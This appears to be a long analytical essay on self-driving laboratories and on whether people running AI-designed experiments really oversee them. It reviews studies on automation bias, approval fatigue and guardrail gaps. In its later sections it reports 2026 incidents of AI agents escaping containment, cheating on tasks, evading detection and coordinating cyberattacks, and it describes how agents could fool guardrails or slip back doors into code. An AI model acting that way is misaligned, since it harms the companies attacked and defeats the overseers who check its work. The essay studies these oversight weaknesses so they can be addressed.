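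Engineers call a laboratory that runs a closed loop a *self-driving laboratory*. Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, reviewed the evidence on how much such laboratories speed up the search for better materials. Their main measure is the *acceleration factor*:

$$AF = \frac{n_{\text{ref}}}{n_{\text{AL}}}$$

Here $n_{\text{AL}}$ is the number of experiments the learning algorithm needs to reach a given performance, and $n_{\text{ref}}$ is the number a reference method needs. The reported factors ranged from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6.

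The most common reference method was choosing experiments at random. Only two of the 33 factors in the review involve a comparison with people, and both are 1.3. In one, an algorithm found the best temperature for making a material in 10 trials, while human experts needed 13 or 14. In the other, a search for battery electrolytes, random search did better than a person. These comparisons are too few, and the problems too simple, to show how much a good scientist would lose by working without the algorithm.

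In a third comparison, described by Adesiji and colleagues, Shields and colleagues had 50 expert chemists and an algorithm each try to improve the yield of a chemical reaction with ten adjustable settings. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments. By the fifteenth, the algorithm was ahead on average, and within 50 experiments it found the best possible conditions, which none of the chemists did. Background knowledge seems to help most at the start, while an algorithm makes better use of results as they accumulate.

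The acceleration factor counts experiments, not days, so an algorithm can need fewer experiments than random search and still take longer. The chance that $n$ random experiments all miss the best 1% of options is $0.99^n$, which falls to a half at 69 experiments. At the median factor of 6, an algorithm would need about 12. This would save a lot of material, but running them one at a time in a closed loop with 7.5-day rounds would take 90 days. A human team could run all 69 random experiments in a single batch and finish in 10 days.

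Adaptive choice also matters less once the number of experiments is large. Adesiji and colleagues measured the *enhancement factor*, which is the algorithm's best result divided by the reference method's best result after the same number of experiments. It typically peaked at 10 to 20 experiments per adjustable setting and then declined, because random sampling also finds good results given enough experiments. For a material with four settings, the algorithm's advantage would be greatest after roughly 40 to 80 experiments and smaller after thousands.

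Only seven of the 33 factors come from new physical experiments, while 19 come from replaying tables of earlier results and seven from computer models. A replay has no spilled samples, broken instruments or late deliveries, so the factors from replays can't measure how much time people spend dealing with such problems.

Researchers have suggested better ways to report speed. *Exploring Benchmarks for Self-Driving Labs using Color Matching* (2023) describes a simple test in which a robotic system mixes colours to match a target. It proposes measuring efficiency per sample, so that laboratories running different numbers of samples in parallel can be compared. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) lists ways to inflate an acceleration factor, such as running instruments in parallel, using easier tests, or leaving out set-up time and human labour. The factor can then rise even as the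 same resources produce fewer confirmed findings. The paper recommends reporting operating time, calendar time and human work separately.

### Six rounds at Ginkgo

OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, ran a much larger test of a closed loop. GPT-5 designed mixtures for *cell-free protein synthesis*, which makes proteins in a solution containing the machinery of broken-open cells. The aim was to reduce the cost per gram of a fluorescent test protein. Robots prepared and measured the mixtures in plates, each holding 78 different mixtures in four copies, and the results went back to GPT-5.

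Smith, Wong and colleagues report in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* that the project tested 29,527 mixtures in six rounds, or nearly 5,000 per round. In OpenAI's earlier work on copying DNA, human scientists ran eight to ten reactions at a time. The two projects had different aims, so the comparison doesn't measure relative speed, but it gives a sense of how many more experiments robots can run in each round.

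The rounds were still slow. Six rounds took six months, or about 30 days each, although a reaction normally took 20 hours. The last three rounds took two months, or about 20 days each. Even at that faster pace, the reaction accounted for only about 4% of the time. Smith and colleagues do not break down the remaining 96%. Some of it was presumably machine time, since a round contained between 32 and 146 plates and the laboratory also had other work. But people made substantial changes between rounds:

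| Round | Plates | What people changed before or during the round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | reformulated chemical stocks because repeated measurements varied too much |
| 2 | 32 | bought extra ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested, for use in later rounds |
| 3 | 64 | afterwards changed the DNA template and the way they prepared the cell extract |
| 4 | 48 | gave GPT-5 web access, analysis software, more data and a paper describing the best existing recipe |
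| 5 | 62 | kept a similar approach |
| 6 | 128 | scored GPT-5's designs against a rubric that experts wrote |

Ginkgo's staff also wrote all the protocols that controlled the machines, and prepared, loaded and unloaded the ingredients. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the project needed human oversight to improve protocols and handle ingredients. Jobs like these are easy to overlook. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) divides the cycle of a self-driving laboratory into seven steps, from representing what is known to updating the model and repeating, but the steps don't include buying chemicals or finding out why a stock solution keeps forming solid particles.

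The cheapest mixture cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the $698 that Smith and colleagues calculated from another research group's published results. This comparison doesn't show how long skilled people would have taken to find an equally good recipe, and it uses figures from two different laboratories. The 40% figure comes from reactions in small tubes, not the plates the robots used for screening, and Smith and colleagues describe retesting the best mixtures in tubes by hand.

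The largest improvement came in the fourth round, after people had changed the DNA template and the cell extract and had given GPT-5 web access and the competing recipe. Because these changes came at about the same time, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from GPT-5's choices. The experiment shows that a language model can design thousands of experiments that robots can run, with only two of the 480 plates seriously flawed. It is weaker evidence that removing people from lab work shortens a project, because people were still responsible for the changes between rounds.

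### Berkeley's A-Lab

The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, the best-known early self-driving laboratory for materials, had much shorter rounds. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how its robots weigh and mix powders, heat them in furnaces, and identify the products by how they scatter X-rays. Software trained on published recipes proposed up to five ways to make each target material. If none produced a sample that was more than half target material, a second algorithm used the failures to choose new recipes.

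In the corrected version of the paper, the laboratory made 36 of 57 target materials in 17 days of continuous operation (unrelated to the 17-day cycle above). It tested 353 recipes, about 21 a day, each with a heating time of only four hours. Because it worked on many targets at once, it could adapt its search for each target without leaving its furnaces idle.

Feedback from the laboratory's own results contributed less than the headline suggests, since 30 of the 36 successes came from recipes based on published literature. The second algorithm, which used that feedback, improved the yield for nine targets, including six for which the first recipes had produced nothing. It also recorded which pairs of ingredients reacted to form which intermediate products, so the laboratory could skip further tests of recipes that would lead to intermediates it had already seen. This cut the number of possible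 experiments by up to 80% for some targets.

The original A-Lab paper claimed 41 novel compounds from 58 targets, but other chemists disputed both whether the X-ray data identified the compounds and whether the compounds were new. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) used the claim as an example of the pitfalls of automated materials discovery. According to Chemistry World, Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab researchers, replied that he had "no doubt that a human can perform a higher-quality refinement on these samples". He said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, not to match the best human analysis.

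In their later *Author Correction*, the A-Lab researchers wrote that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. They removed one compound because the software's training data had mistakenly included it. They also re-analysed the X-ray data by hand, confirmed 36 of the remaining 40 successes, and judged the other four inconclusive. In a closed loop, software would have acted on those results before anyone checked them.

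People also did some of the chemistry. The researchers reground failed samples by hand and heated them to higher temperatures, which produced two more targets and raised the success rate to 67%. The laboratory's algorithm could not do this because regrinding was outside its range of actions. The 17 days cover only the robots' operation, not the checking and repairs that followed. Szymanski and colleagues didn't have human chemists attempt the same 57 targets, so the A-Lab's results can't be used to compare its speed with people's.

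### Why a cleverer scientist might still have to wait

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, considers a much more capable AI than any of these laboratories used. He imagines millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He guesses that it could increase the rate of major discoveries in biology at least tenfold, compressing 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten.

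He does not expect 100 years of progress in one year, because cells and animals develop at their own speed and some experiments have to follow others. He thinks every field needs some minimum number of rounds of experiments to learn what nobody could work out by reasoning, and that each round has a minimum delay. Running many experiments in parallel helps but does not remove the delay.

The tenfold gain exceeds the cap of 2.4 in the 17-day example because Amodei expects most of it to come from better ideas, not faster rounds. He points out that a small number of researchers make many of the important discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than the number of experiments. He also notes that biologists had known about CRISPR since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. Even instant experiments would not have sped up gene editing during those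 years if nobody had thought to try it.

The CRISPR example is persuasive in hindsight, but it leaves out the ideas that looked equally promising at the time and failed. If a cleverer system proposed many more ideas and most were wrong, somebody would still have to test them all. Amodei presents his estimates as educated guesses, and they depend on how well the system could tell good ideas from bad ones before an experiment.

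His argument doesn't require robots. He expects AI to run experiments by controlling laboratory equipment or by telling people what to do, "as a Principal Investigator would to their graduate students". If people do the lab work, their number could limit the pace of research. If each discovery still needed as much lab work as it does now, making ten times as many discoveries would require either many more people or ways to learn more from each experiment.

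Amodei also expects AI to find ways around slow experiments, for example by developing cell tests that replace work on live animals. Replacing the 90-day mouse study in the earlier table with a seven-day cell test would shorten the human-run round from 93 days to 10, but human bench work would rise from 3% of the round to 30%.

### When the experiment runs on a computer

Some experiments run entirely on computers. In AI research, an experiment might consist of changing a training method, running the code and measuring the result. Computing power still limits this work, and a large training run can take weeks, but many tests finish in minutes.

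The human step slows research most in work where researchers can try many small changes in quick succession. Suppose a test takes ten minutes and a person takes four hours on average to look at the result and approve the next test. The human step then takes up 96% of the cycle, and removing it would make the cycle 25 times faster. After a 30-day training run, the same four-hour delay would add less than 1%.

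Software can also run the code, so people only need to choose what to run and review it. Software development offers the best evidence on what happens to review when AI speeds up the steps before it, though that evidence isn't a direct test of research.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a business software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double the engineers' output. Output was measured in *pull requests*, sets of proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they become part of the product. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. The number per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Some of that increase may have had causes other than AI, and the researchers more conservatively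 estimate that AI made developers about 1.5 times as productive by this measure.

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

The remaining human review also became less thorough. The share of pull requests that received a review with a written comment fell from about 39% to about 21%, while reviewers approved about half without comment throughout. The typical reviewer wrote about three commented reviews a month both before and after. At that pace, commenting on 39% of the larger volume would have taken about three times as many reviewers as in early 2025. AI didn't speed up careful review, and the company kept up mostly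 by carefully reviewing a smaller share of pull requests.

After allowing for size, He and colleagues also found that AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to the final decision than other changes by the same developer in the same month. They consider this estimate conservative because the company began approving some changes automatically towards the end of the period. But nobody assigned changes to AI at random, and developers may have used it for work that was harder in ways size doesn't capture.

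The evidence conflicts on why the reviews took longer. A study by He and colleagues found that AI-written changes received more comments but did not go through more rounds of revision. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code. It also cites Duma and colleagues, who found that many AI-written pull requests received no review, and that people often steered the AI system instead of checking its code independently.

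He and colleagues found no sudden fall in quality. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of merged changes, and AI-written changes were not followed by unusually many bug fixes within two weeks. These measures would miss defects that take longer to appear, and the researchers say they can't rule out harm to quality. A company can usually fix faulty code later, but a laboratory that skips the same check may have already run the experiment by the time it finds a fault.

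## Do the people who run the experiments control what is done?

How much control people get from a veto over experiments depends mostly on whether they can tell good proposals from bad ones. But having people run the experiments also offers some protection that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement.

| What the human step provides | How it protects | Does it work if the person isn't paying attention? |
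|---|---|---|
| Physical limits | the system can't reach equipment, materials or networks except through a person | yes |
| Delay | hours or days pass between a proposal and its effects | only if somebody else uses the time to look |
| A chance to refuse | a person can decide not to go ahead | no |
| A record | the laboratory's notes show who did what, and when | partly, since the notes may leave out the reasons |
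| A responsible person | somebody answers for the result and so has a reason to be careful | only afterwards, when people trace what went wrong |

The physical limits are the most dependable. A system that can only print a suggestion can't open a valve, however careless its reader is. But these limits are much weaker when the experiment is a computer program, because a person who runs code the system wrote only starts it, and the code carries out the experiment.

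Bengio and colleagues wouldn't use an untrusted AI agent to help design safe superintelligence, because it might propose code with back doors (hidden means of access) that people might not be able to detect. Their case for trusting a Scientist AI therefore depends more on the predictor's honesty than on humans carrying out its suggestions.

### Following a protocol and understanding it

Suppose a Scientist AI gives a technician a protocol: heat 100 pesticide-coated seeds at 40 °C for six hours and weigh them every hour. She can check that the oven is at the right temperature, the fume hood works and the laboratory has a licence for the pesticide, but she can't tell from the protocol what the weights are for.

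The seeds lose weight in storage, and there are two theories about why. If they are drying out, the weight should level off after about two hours. If the pesticide is evaporating, the loss should continue at a steady rate. The last four weighings therefore matter most. A technician who knew this would repeat the run if the balance failed in the fourth hour, whereas one who didn't might just fill the gap with the previous reading. The informed technician might also suggest weighing some uncoated seeds alongside to get a clearer answer.

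Knowing why an experiment is being run also matters for safety. The steps would be the same if somebody wanted to make a banned pesticide last longer, and the experimenters couldn't tell the difference from the bench work alone.

A person who sees one protocol at a time also can't see what the system left out. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) describes a test in which The AI Scientist v2, a system that automates machine-learning research, generated 1,000 research ideas without running any of them. When the prompt included references to the best published results, the 350 ideas that named a benchmark tended to use easier benchmarks. Without those references, the choices were more evenly spread.

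No single idea would have looked wrong, because researchers often use easy benchmarks. The skew was visible only across hundreds of proposals. Similarly, if an experiment generator wrongly dropped a theory, each of its protocols could be sensible even though none of them tested that theory. The people choosing experiments would need to see the theories the generator was comparing and the candidates it passed over.

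### When a machine's advice is wrong

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the clearest experimental estimate comes from Dratsch and colleagues, who had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms. The researchers showed them suggestions from a simulated AI, which the radiologists believed was a new product. The suggestions were right for the first ten images, which built trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

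| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the images wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The exact figures may not apply in hospitals, because the researchers chose how often the suggestions were wrong.

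A randomised trial in Pakistan found a smaller effect with a language model. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course that included critically evaluating AI output. They were free to consult GPT-4o's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average and the others 84.9%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. Since only half of their recommendations contained errors, the effect on those cases was probably about twice as large.

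Studies of older software found similar results. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites a meta-analysis by Lyell and Coiera, which found that wrong advice from decision-support systems made an incorrect clinical judgement 26% more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested annotations. They were less likely to correct an error attributed to AI when correcting it took extra effort. This is worrying for laboratories, where rejecting a proposal often means designing another experiment or leaving the equipment idle.

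*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine recruited online crowd workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did tasks close to their real work, the effect was much weaker or absent.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports that, in a real clinical setting, doctors whose patients had used a chatbot before the consultation wrote notes indistinguishable from other doctors' notes. That analysis looked for copying but doesn't show whether the doctors would have caught a mistake. A biologist judging a proposal in her own speciality would probably do better than a crowd worker. But the radiologists were also experts doing a familiar task, so expertise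 isn't a reliable defence.

### Approving requests all day

The best figures on how people respond to an AI agent's requests come from programming. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by default asked users for permission before it ran commands or changed files. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the requests led to "approval fatigue", with people no longer paying close attention to what they were approving.

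That rate is weak evidence by itself, because most of the requests were probably harmless. Anthropic therefore ran a test with 1,053 paid testers, in which a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the ordinary requests partway through each session. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers refused six of the 116 that it let through, compared with about 16 if their refusals had been independent of the classifier's. Together, the two checks would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, so the human check added almost nothing. Anthropic published these figures to justify making the classifier the default. The testers also weren't protecting their own work, and people may be more careful when they are.

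Users paid more attention to larger decisions. When Claude Code presented a plan for approval, they rejected it 39% of the time. Many of those rejections probably had nothing to do with safety, since people also turn down plans that are clumsy or irrelevant. Still, people seem to engage more with a few plans than with many small requests, which suggests that a laboratory should ask its scientists to approve each line of research rather than every run.

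Users also check fewer individual actions as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, about 9% of the time compared with 5% for new users.

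A technician who spends three days at the bench on one experiment has many more chances to notice a problem than a programmer who clicks on a prompt. That advantage disappears with large batches. When GPT-5 designed nearly 5,000 mixtures per round for Ginkgo's robots, nobody could have considered each one separately.

### Arguments that come with a proposal

A Scientist AI's proposals would come with reasons, which could persuade people to run an experiment they should refuse. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how persuasive current models are, using 18,978 conversations. In one study, the models shifted people's opinions on British policy issues by 4.6 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters, who had picked the issues and spent about eight hours researching them. In another, people could donate any part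 of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to professional fundraisers.

The advantage seems to come from volume. The models wrote 294 words per reply and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and message length, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people could hardly tell when their partner was making things up.

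Those models were instructed to persuade, whereas a Scientist AI would get no reward for persuading under consequence invariance. But if a large number of claims is convincing whether or not they are true, such a system might still overwhelm a reader by listing every reason it has. The participants were also online volunteers, not scientists reading about their own field. The AI's advantage was slightly smaller among better-informed people (5.4 points) than among less-informed ones (7.0 points).

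A laboratory could reduce the risk by limiting each proposal to a short statement of which theories the experiment would distinguish between and what each predicts. For the technician with the seeds, two sentences would be enough.

### Screening by a second Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues would use the Scientist AI as a guardrail for the experiment generator, rather than rely on the person at the bench to recognise a dangerous experiment. They suggest that another instance could guard the Scientist AI itself when the stakes are high.

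The guardrail lists plausible interpretations of a safety rule, estimates the probability that the proposal would violate at least one of them, and rejects the proposal if that probability is above a threshold. Suppose the rule is "release nothing harmful" and the experiment would vent a solvent outdoors. A narrow reading that covers only living organisms allows this, while a broader reading that covers chemicals gives a 30% chance of a violation. Because violating either reading counts, the risk is 30%, and a threshold of 5% would block the experiment. If the guardrail instead averaged the two readings, with 90% of the weight on the narrow one, the risk would be 3% and the experiment would be allowed.

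This kind of screening should catch known hazards that a tired person would miss, but it has at least three gaps.

The guardrail can miss hazards that are absent from the data, because it can estimate a risk only if at least one of its theories predicts the harm. If a new compound is toxic in a way that nobody has seen before, every theory may predict that it is safe. This is more likely to matter because the generator favours informative experiments, which are often in areas that scientists know little about. A second instance trained on the same data would miss the same hazards.

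Checkers that differ from one another might do better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors received ChatGPT-5.1's advice on six cases, with errors planted in three. Half of them also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, averaged across three models from different families, and they scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. The trial tested the two cues together, so the rating's own contribution is unknown, but the result suggests that a guardrail could help people by showing them its risk estimate as well as by blocking proposals.

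Having a person carry out the experiment also doesn't protect against deliberate misuse by that person. The guardrail judges a proposal by the context it receives, and a user can leave out the purpose, as somebody might with the seeds. A user who controls the system may also be able to switch the guardrail off.

The guardrail could also approve steps that are harmless separately but not together. If the threshold is 1% and a project consists of 100 experiments that each carry an independent 0.5% risk of harm, every experiment passes, but the chance that at least one does harm is $1 - 0.995^{100}$, or about 39%. A harmful combination is even harder to detect if two laboratories each make one ingredient. A guardrail with access to one user's earlier queries could detect a pattern in them, but it wouldn't have access to the other laboratory's queries.

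Bengio and colleagues would have the guardrail pass some ambiguous or high-risk cases to humans. This could work well, since people who see five difficult proposals a month should examine them more carefully than people who see 500 routine ones. But the system's own estimates would be least helpful in these cases.

### Review by committee

Laboratories already have a check that doesn't depend on the person running the experiment. Ethics committees review studies on people before the studies begin, and biosafety committees review work with dangerous organisms or altered genes. Committee members don't work on the project, and they can demand changes or refuse permission. They also consider the purpose of the work, so a committee reviewing the seed experiment would ask what the weights were for.

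These committees depend on honest applications and usually see only one institution's work, so they could miss the same combinations as the guardrail. Review can also take weeks, which is too slow to approve each experiment separately in a ten-day cycle. A committee would instead have to approve a range of procedures in advance, and the Scientist AI could then propose experiments within that range.

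A physics laboratory has tried something similar without a person approving each experiment. In *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (2026), human researchers built the apparatus and set its operating limits. AI agents then chose the research question and ran the experiments, each of which a software safety agent had to approve. This approach suits equipment whose dangers depend mainly on settings such as power or temperature. It would be much harder to list in advance every dangerous thing a biologist could do with a cell culture.

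A probability threshold is probably the wrong tool for the most dangerous experiments. Bengio and colleagues cite gain-of-function research, in which scientists give an organism new abilities, as a field where people have applied the precautionary principle. The principle calls for careful assessment before anyone takes a risk whose worst outcome would be catastrophic and whose likelihood is unknown. If a guardrail's estimate of the danger were far too low, it would let the experiment through. A rule that always sent such work to a committee would not depend on the estimate.

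### What a human step would have prevented in 2026

Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) discusses incidents in which AI agents with direct access to computer systems escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, tried to evade detection, and coordinated on goals nobody had given them, including cyberattacks. One of the targets was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bengio attributes this behaviour largely to training that imitates people and then rewards success.

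If people had carried out every action outside the system, the agents could not have attacked anyone directly. They could only have written text for somebody to read, and few people would have typed in an attack on another company. Coordination would also have been far slower if every message between agents had gone through a person. But this rule works only if developers can enforce it, and these agents had already escaped the limits their developers set.

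Requiring people to *approve* the agents' actions would have prevented much less. If people had approved dangerous requests as readily as Anthropic's testers did, they would have let about six in seven through. Neither arrangement would have removed the tendency to cheat. An agent trained in the same way could propose an experiment sure to give a flattering result, and a person could carry it out faithfully. The Scientist AI's design is meant to address that problem in training.

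### Testing the checkers

Having people run the experiments is a real check on the AI when they do the physical work themselves, know which theories an experiment would distinguish between, and can refuse without serious consequences. It is close to a formality when they run code they haven't read or follow steps without being told the reasons. Most laboratories would fall somewhere in between, and their staff might not know how much of a check they provide.

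The people who run the experiments could test themselves to find out whether they control what is done. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI scientists, treats human oversight as another verification stage whose reliability somebody has to establish. Otherwise an unchecked result can pass for one that a person has verified. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) describes a procedure for checking AI's work in science, which includes establishing the right answer independently and introducing a known error to see whether the checker finds it.

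A laboratory could test how well its staff review proposals by occasionally slipping in a flawed protocol and withdrawing it before anyone ran it. If the staff caught 18 out of 20, their approval of the other proposals would be some evidence that those were sound. If they caught only three, they would still provide delay, physical limits and a record, but the software would in effect be choosing the experiments.

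## Will competition push people out of the laboratory loop?

A laboratory that keeps people in the loop has to compete with laboratories that don't. The best-known argument that it will lose comes from the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Gwern considers nearly the same arrangement that Bengio and colleagues propose, in which AI answers questions while people approve and carry out every action. Gwern expects such "tool AIs" to lose to "agent AIs", which act for themselves, because agents don't have to wait for a person and learn better by choosing their own data.

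### The price of waiting for a person

The first reason is again Amdahl's law. In Gwern's example, a person overseeing a trading system accounts for half the delay in its decisions. That share grows as the software gets faster, and a firm might then accept a replacement that is worse in most respects if it is faster or cheaper.

Gwern also expects people to become a source of errors, and gives the example of "advanced chess", in which people play with a computer's help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked among the computer's suggestions. From about 2007, more and more games were decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick.

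Unlike chess, laboratory work often involves waiting for cells or animals to grow. As the earlier comparison of round times showed, replacing technicians with robots might make a seven-day cell experiment 1.3 times faster and a 90-day mouse study only 1.03 times faster. Whether gains like these force anyone to automate depends on the competition they face.

Suppose two companies pursue the same drug, and whoever finishes first gets the whole market. Each needs 12 rounds of experiments. One employs technicians, and the other uses robots that save 2.5 days a round, so the company with robots finishes 30 days sooner on average, whatever the experiment. Each company's total time also varies by chance, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20% of its average.

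| What each round waits for | Average time with people | Average time with robots | Chance the robots finish first | Extra losses that would deter automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a 90-day mouse study | 1,116 days | 1,086 days | 54% | 4% of the market |
| 7 days of cell growth | 120 days | 90 days | 84% | 34% |
| 4 hours in a furnace | 38 days | 8 days | over 99% | 50% |

The last column assumes that removing people costs a company a share $c$ of the market's value in accidents, recalls and lawsuits. In the cell-growth race, each company expects half the market if both keep people. If one switches to robots, it expects $84\% - c$, so it gains by switching when $c$ is below 34%. If its rival has already switched, the company expects 16% by keeping people and $50\% - c$ by switching, so the threshold is the same.

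If $c$ is below 34%, both companies switch, and each ends up with $50\% - c$, which is worse than if both had kept people. In the mouse-study race, extra losses of just over 4% are enough to make switching to robots not worthwhile. Gwern's first reason therefore seems strong for quick experiments and weak for slow ones. The example exaggerates the pressure to switch in markets where several companies can sell competing drugs, and understates it where robots also run more experiments per round.

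### Do agents learn better?

Gwern's second reason is that a system performs better when it chooses what to compute, which examples to train on and which experiments to run. In the earlier search for a threshold dose, for example, ten tests chosen one at a time located the threshold as precisely as 1,023 tests chosen in advance.

A human-run loop keeps most of this advantage, because the experiment generator still chooses the tests and a person only carries them out. Most of Gwern's other examples, such as attending to the relevant part of an input or spending longer on a hard question, happen inside a computer and don't require the system to act on the outside world.

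Gwern also offers a proof that the best agent can't be worse than the best tool, since an agent can always decline to act. The proof assumes, as Gwern acknowledges, that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. It also leaves out trust. A customer who only wants advice can buy a system that can do nothing else, but would have to trust an agent not to act. When agents escaped containment in 2026, their companies had intended to confine them.

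A Scientist AI does give up reward from real outcomes, which rivals could use. Gwern describes how YouTube replaced a system that predicted the next video with one that used reinforcement learning to account for the later effects of its recommendations. According to the lead author of the research, this was YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years, partly because it could "lead the users toward a different state". Consequence invariance rules out that kind of training for the predictor. A Scientist AI could make up some of the difference by forecasting later effects when someone asks about them, but it is unclear how much.

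Some AI researchers reply to Gwern that most of a model's ability comes from learning to predict a fixed body of data, and that agency is a fairly small addition. If so, a company that stays with a predictor gives up little intelligence. But a small addition is also easy to make, so a customer could add agency to the predictor.

A Scientist AI's honest predictions might encourage managers to take people out of the loop. *Tools want to become agents* points out that the best plan for reaching a goal makes good use of every resource, including the AI itself. Suppose managers ask a Scientist AI how likely a project is to finish by June, and it estimates 40% with technicians and 70% if it directs robots. Both estimates may be right, and training never rewarded the system for how people respond to them, but the managers would still have a good reason to let it direct the robots.

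### Announced laboratories and working ones

Sponsors are already funding laboratories that use less human labour. Periodic Labs and Lila Sciences, two American companies, want AI to direct robots that run experiments. Google DeepMind announced plans for an automated materials laboratory in Britain in December 2025. A US executive order launched the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme to apply AI to science, in November 2025. The programme's plans include robotic laboratories. AI companies have a commercial reason to supply the software. "Their users want it," according to *Aren't AIs just tools?* from If Anyone Builds It.

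Announcements are much better evidence of what sponsors want than of whether the laboratories can do without people. The automated laboratories that have published detailed results still needed people. Chemists reground failed samples by hand for Berkeley's A-Lab, and Ginkgo's staff reformulated chemical stocks and loaded the ingredients between GPT-5's rounds of experiments.

These examples suggest that people will leave the loop one job at a time, and that they may stop approving experiments before they stop doing bench work. Replacing a technician takes expensive equipment that still breaks down, whereas dropping an approval takes only a change of settings. Anthropic has already taken that step with Claude Code, where people's approvals were doing little good. In a laboratory, the same step would remove the one person who might ask why a particular experiment was next.

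### The arms-race objection

The critic who suggested that a predictor might pass notes to itself also objected that countries and large companies would not want to stop at a non-agentic system. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit nuclear missiles in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) of the 1970s. The critic thinks a similar agreement on AI is much less likely, because a highly capable AI would make its owner richer every day it ran, while missiles are mainly held in reserve as a threat.

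This seems right about the incentive, but it has more to do with whether governments build powerful agents than with who does the laboratory work. A country could race to build agents and still have technicians feeding its laboratory mice, since the mice's biology limits how fast the experiments can go.

The objection is stronger against the Scientist AI's other job, which is to act as a guardrail for agents. LawZero plans to sell or lend the predictor for this purpose, so it doesn't need everyone to give up agents. The critic replies that an agent could fool a guardrail less intelligent than itself, and that a guardrail does little about somebody who releases a dangerous agent without one. Both points are correct, and the first means that the Scientist AI's value for safety depends on keeping up with its rivals.

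Keeping up with competitors costs money. According to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*, Canada is contributing 150 million Canadian dollars to LawZero and Germany 100 million euros, which will pay for researchers, an office in Berlin and LawZero's own computing infrastructure in Canada. The sum is large for a non-profit but small compared with the budgets of the leading AI companies. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that LawZero chose to be a non-profit to insulate itself from market and government pressures. That protects LawZero's decisions, but a drug company that used its predictor would still face competition.

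### AI research, where people are already doing less

Software can do research alone most easily when it has a small piece of code to change, gets a result in minutes and has a score to improve. Much of AI research meets these conditions, unlike much of biology.

Anthropic said in September 2026 that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised that work. Anthropic used its own models to rate who led what, so the figure is a self-assessment. Even if that work had made up 26% of the hours and now took no time at all, Amdahl's law would limit the company to about 1.35 times its former pace.

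In *Research acceleration*, also from September 2026, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If both companies are right about their progress, the human share of the work is shrinking towards choosing questions and judging the answers.

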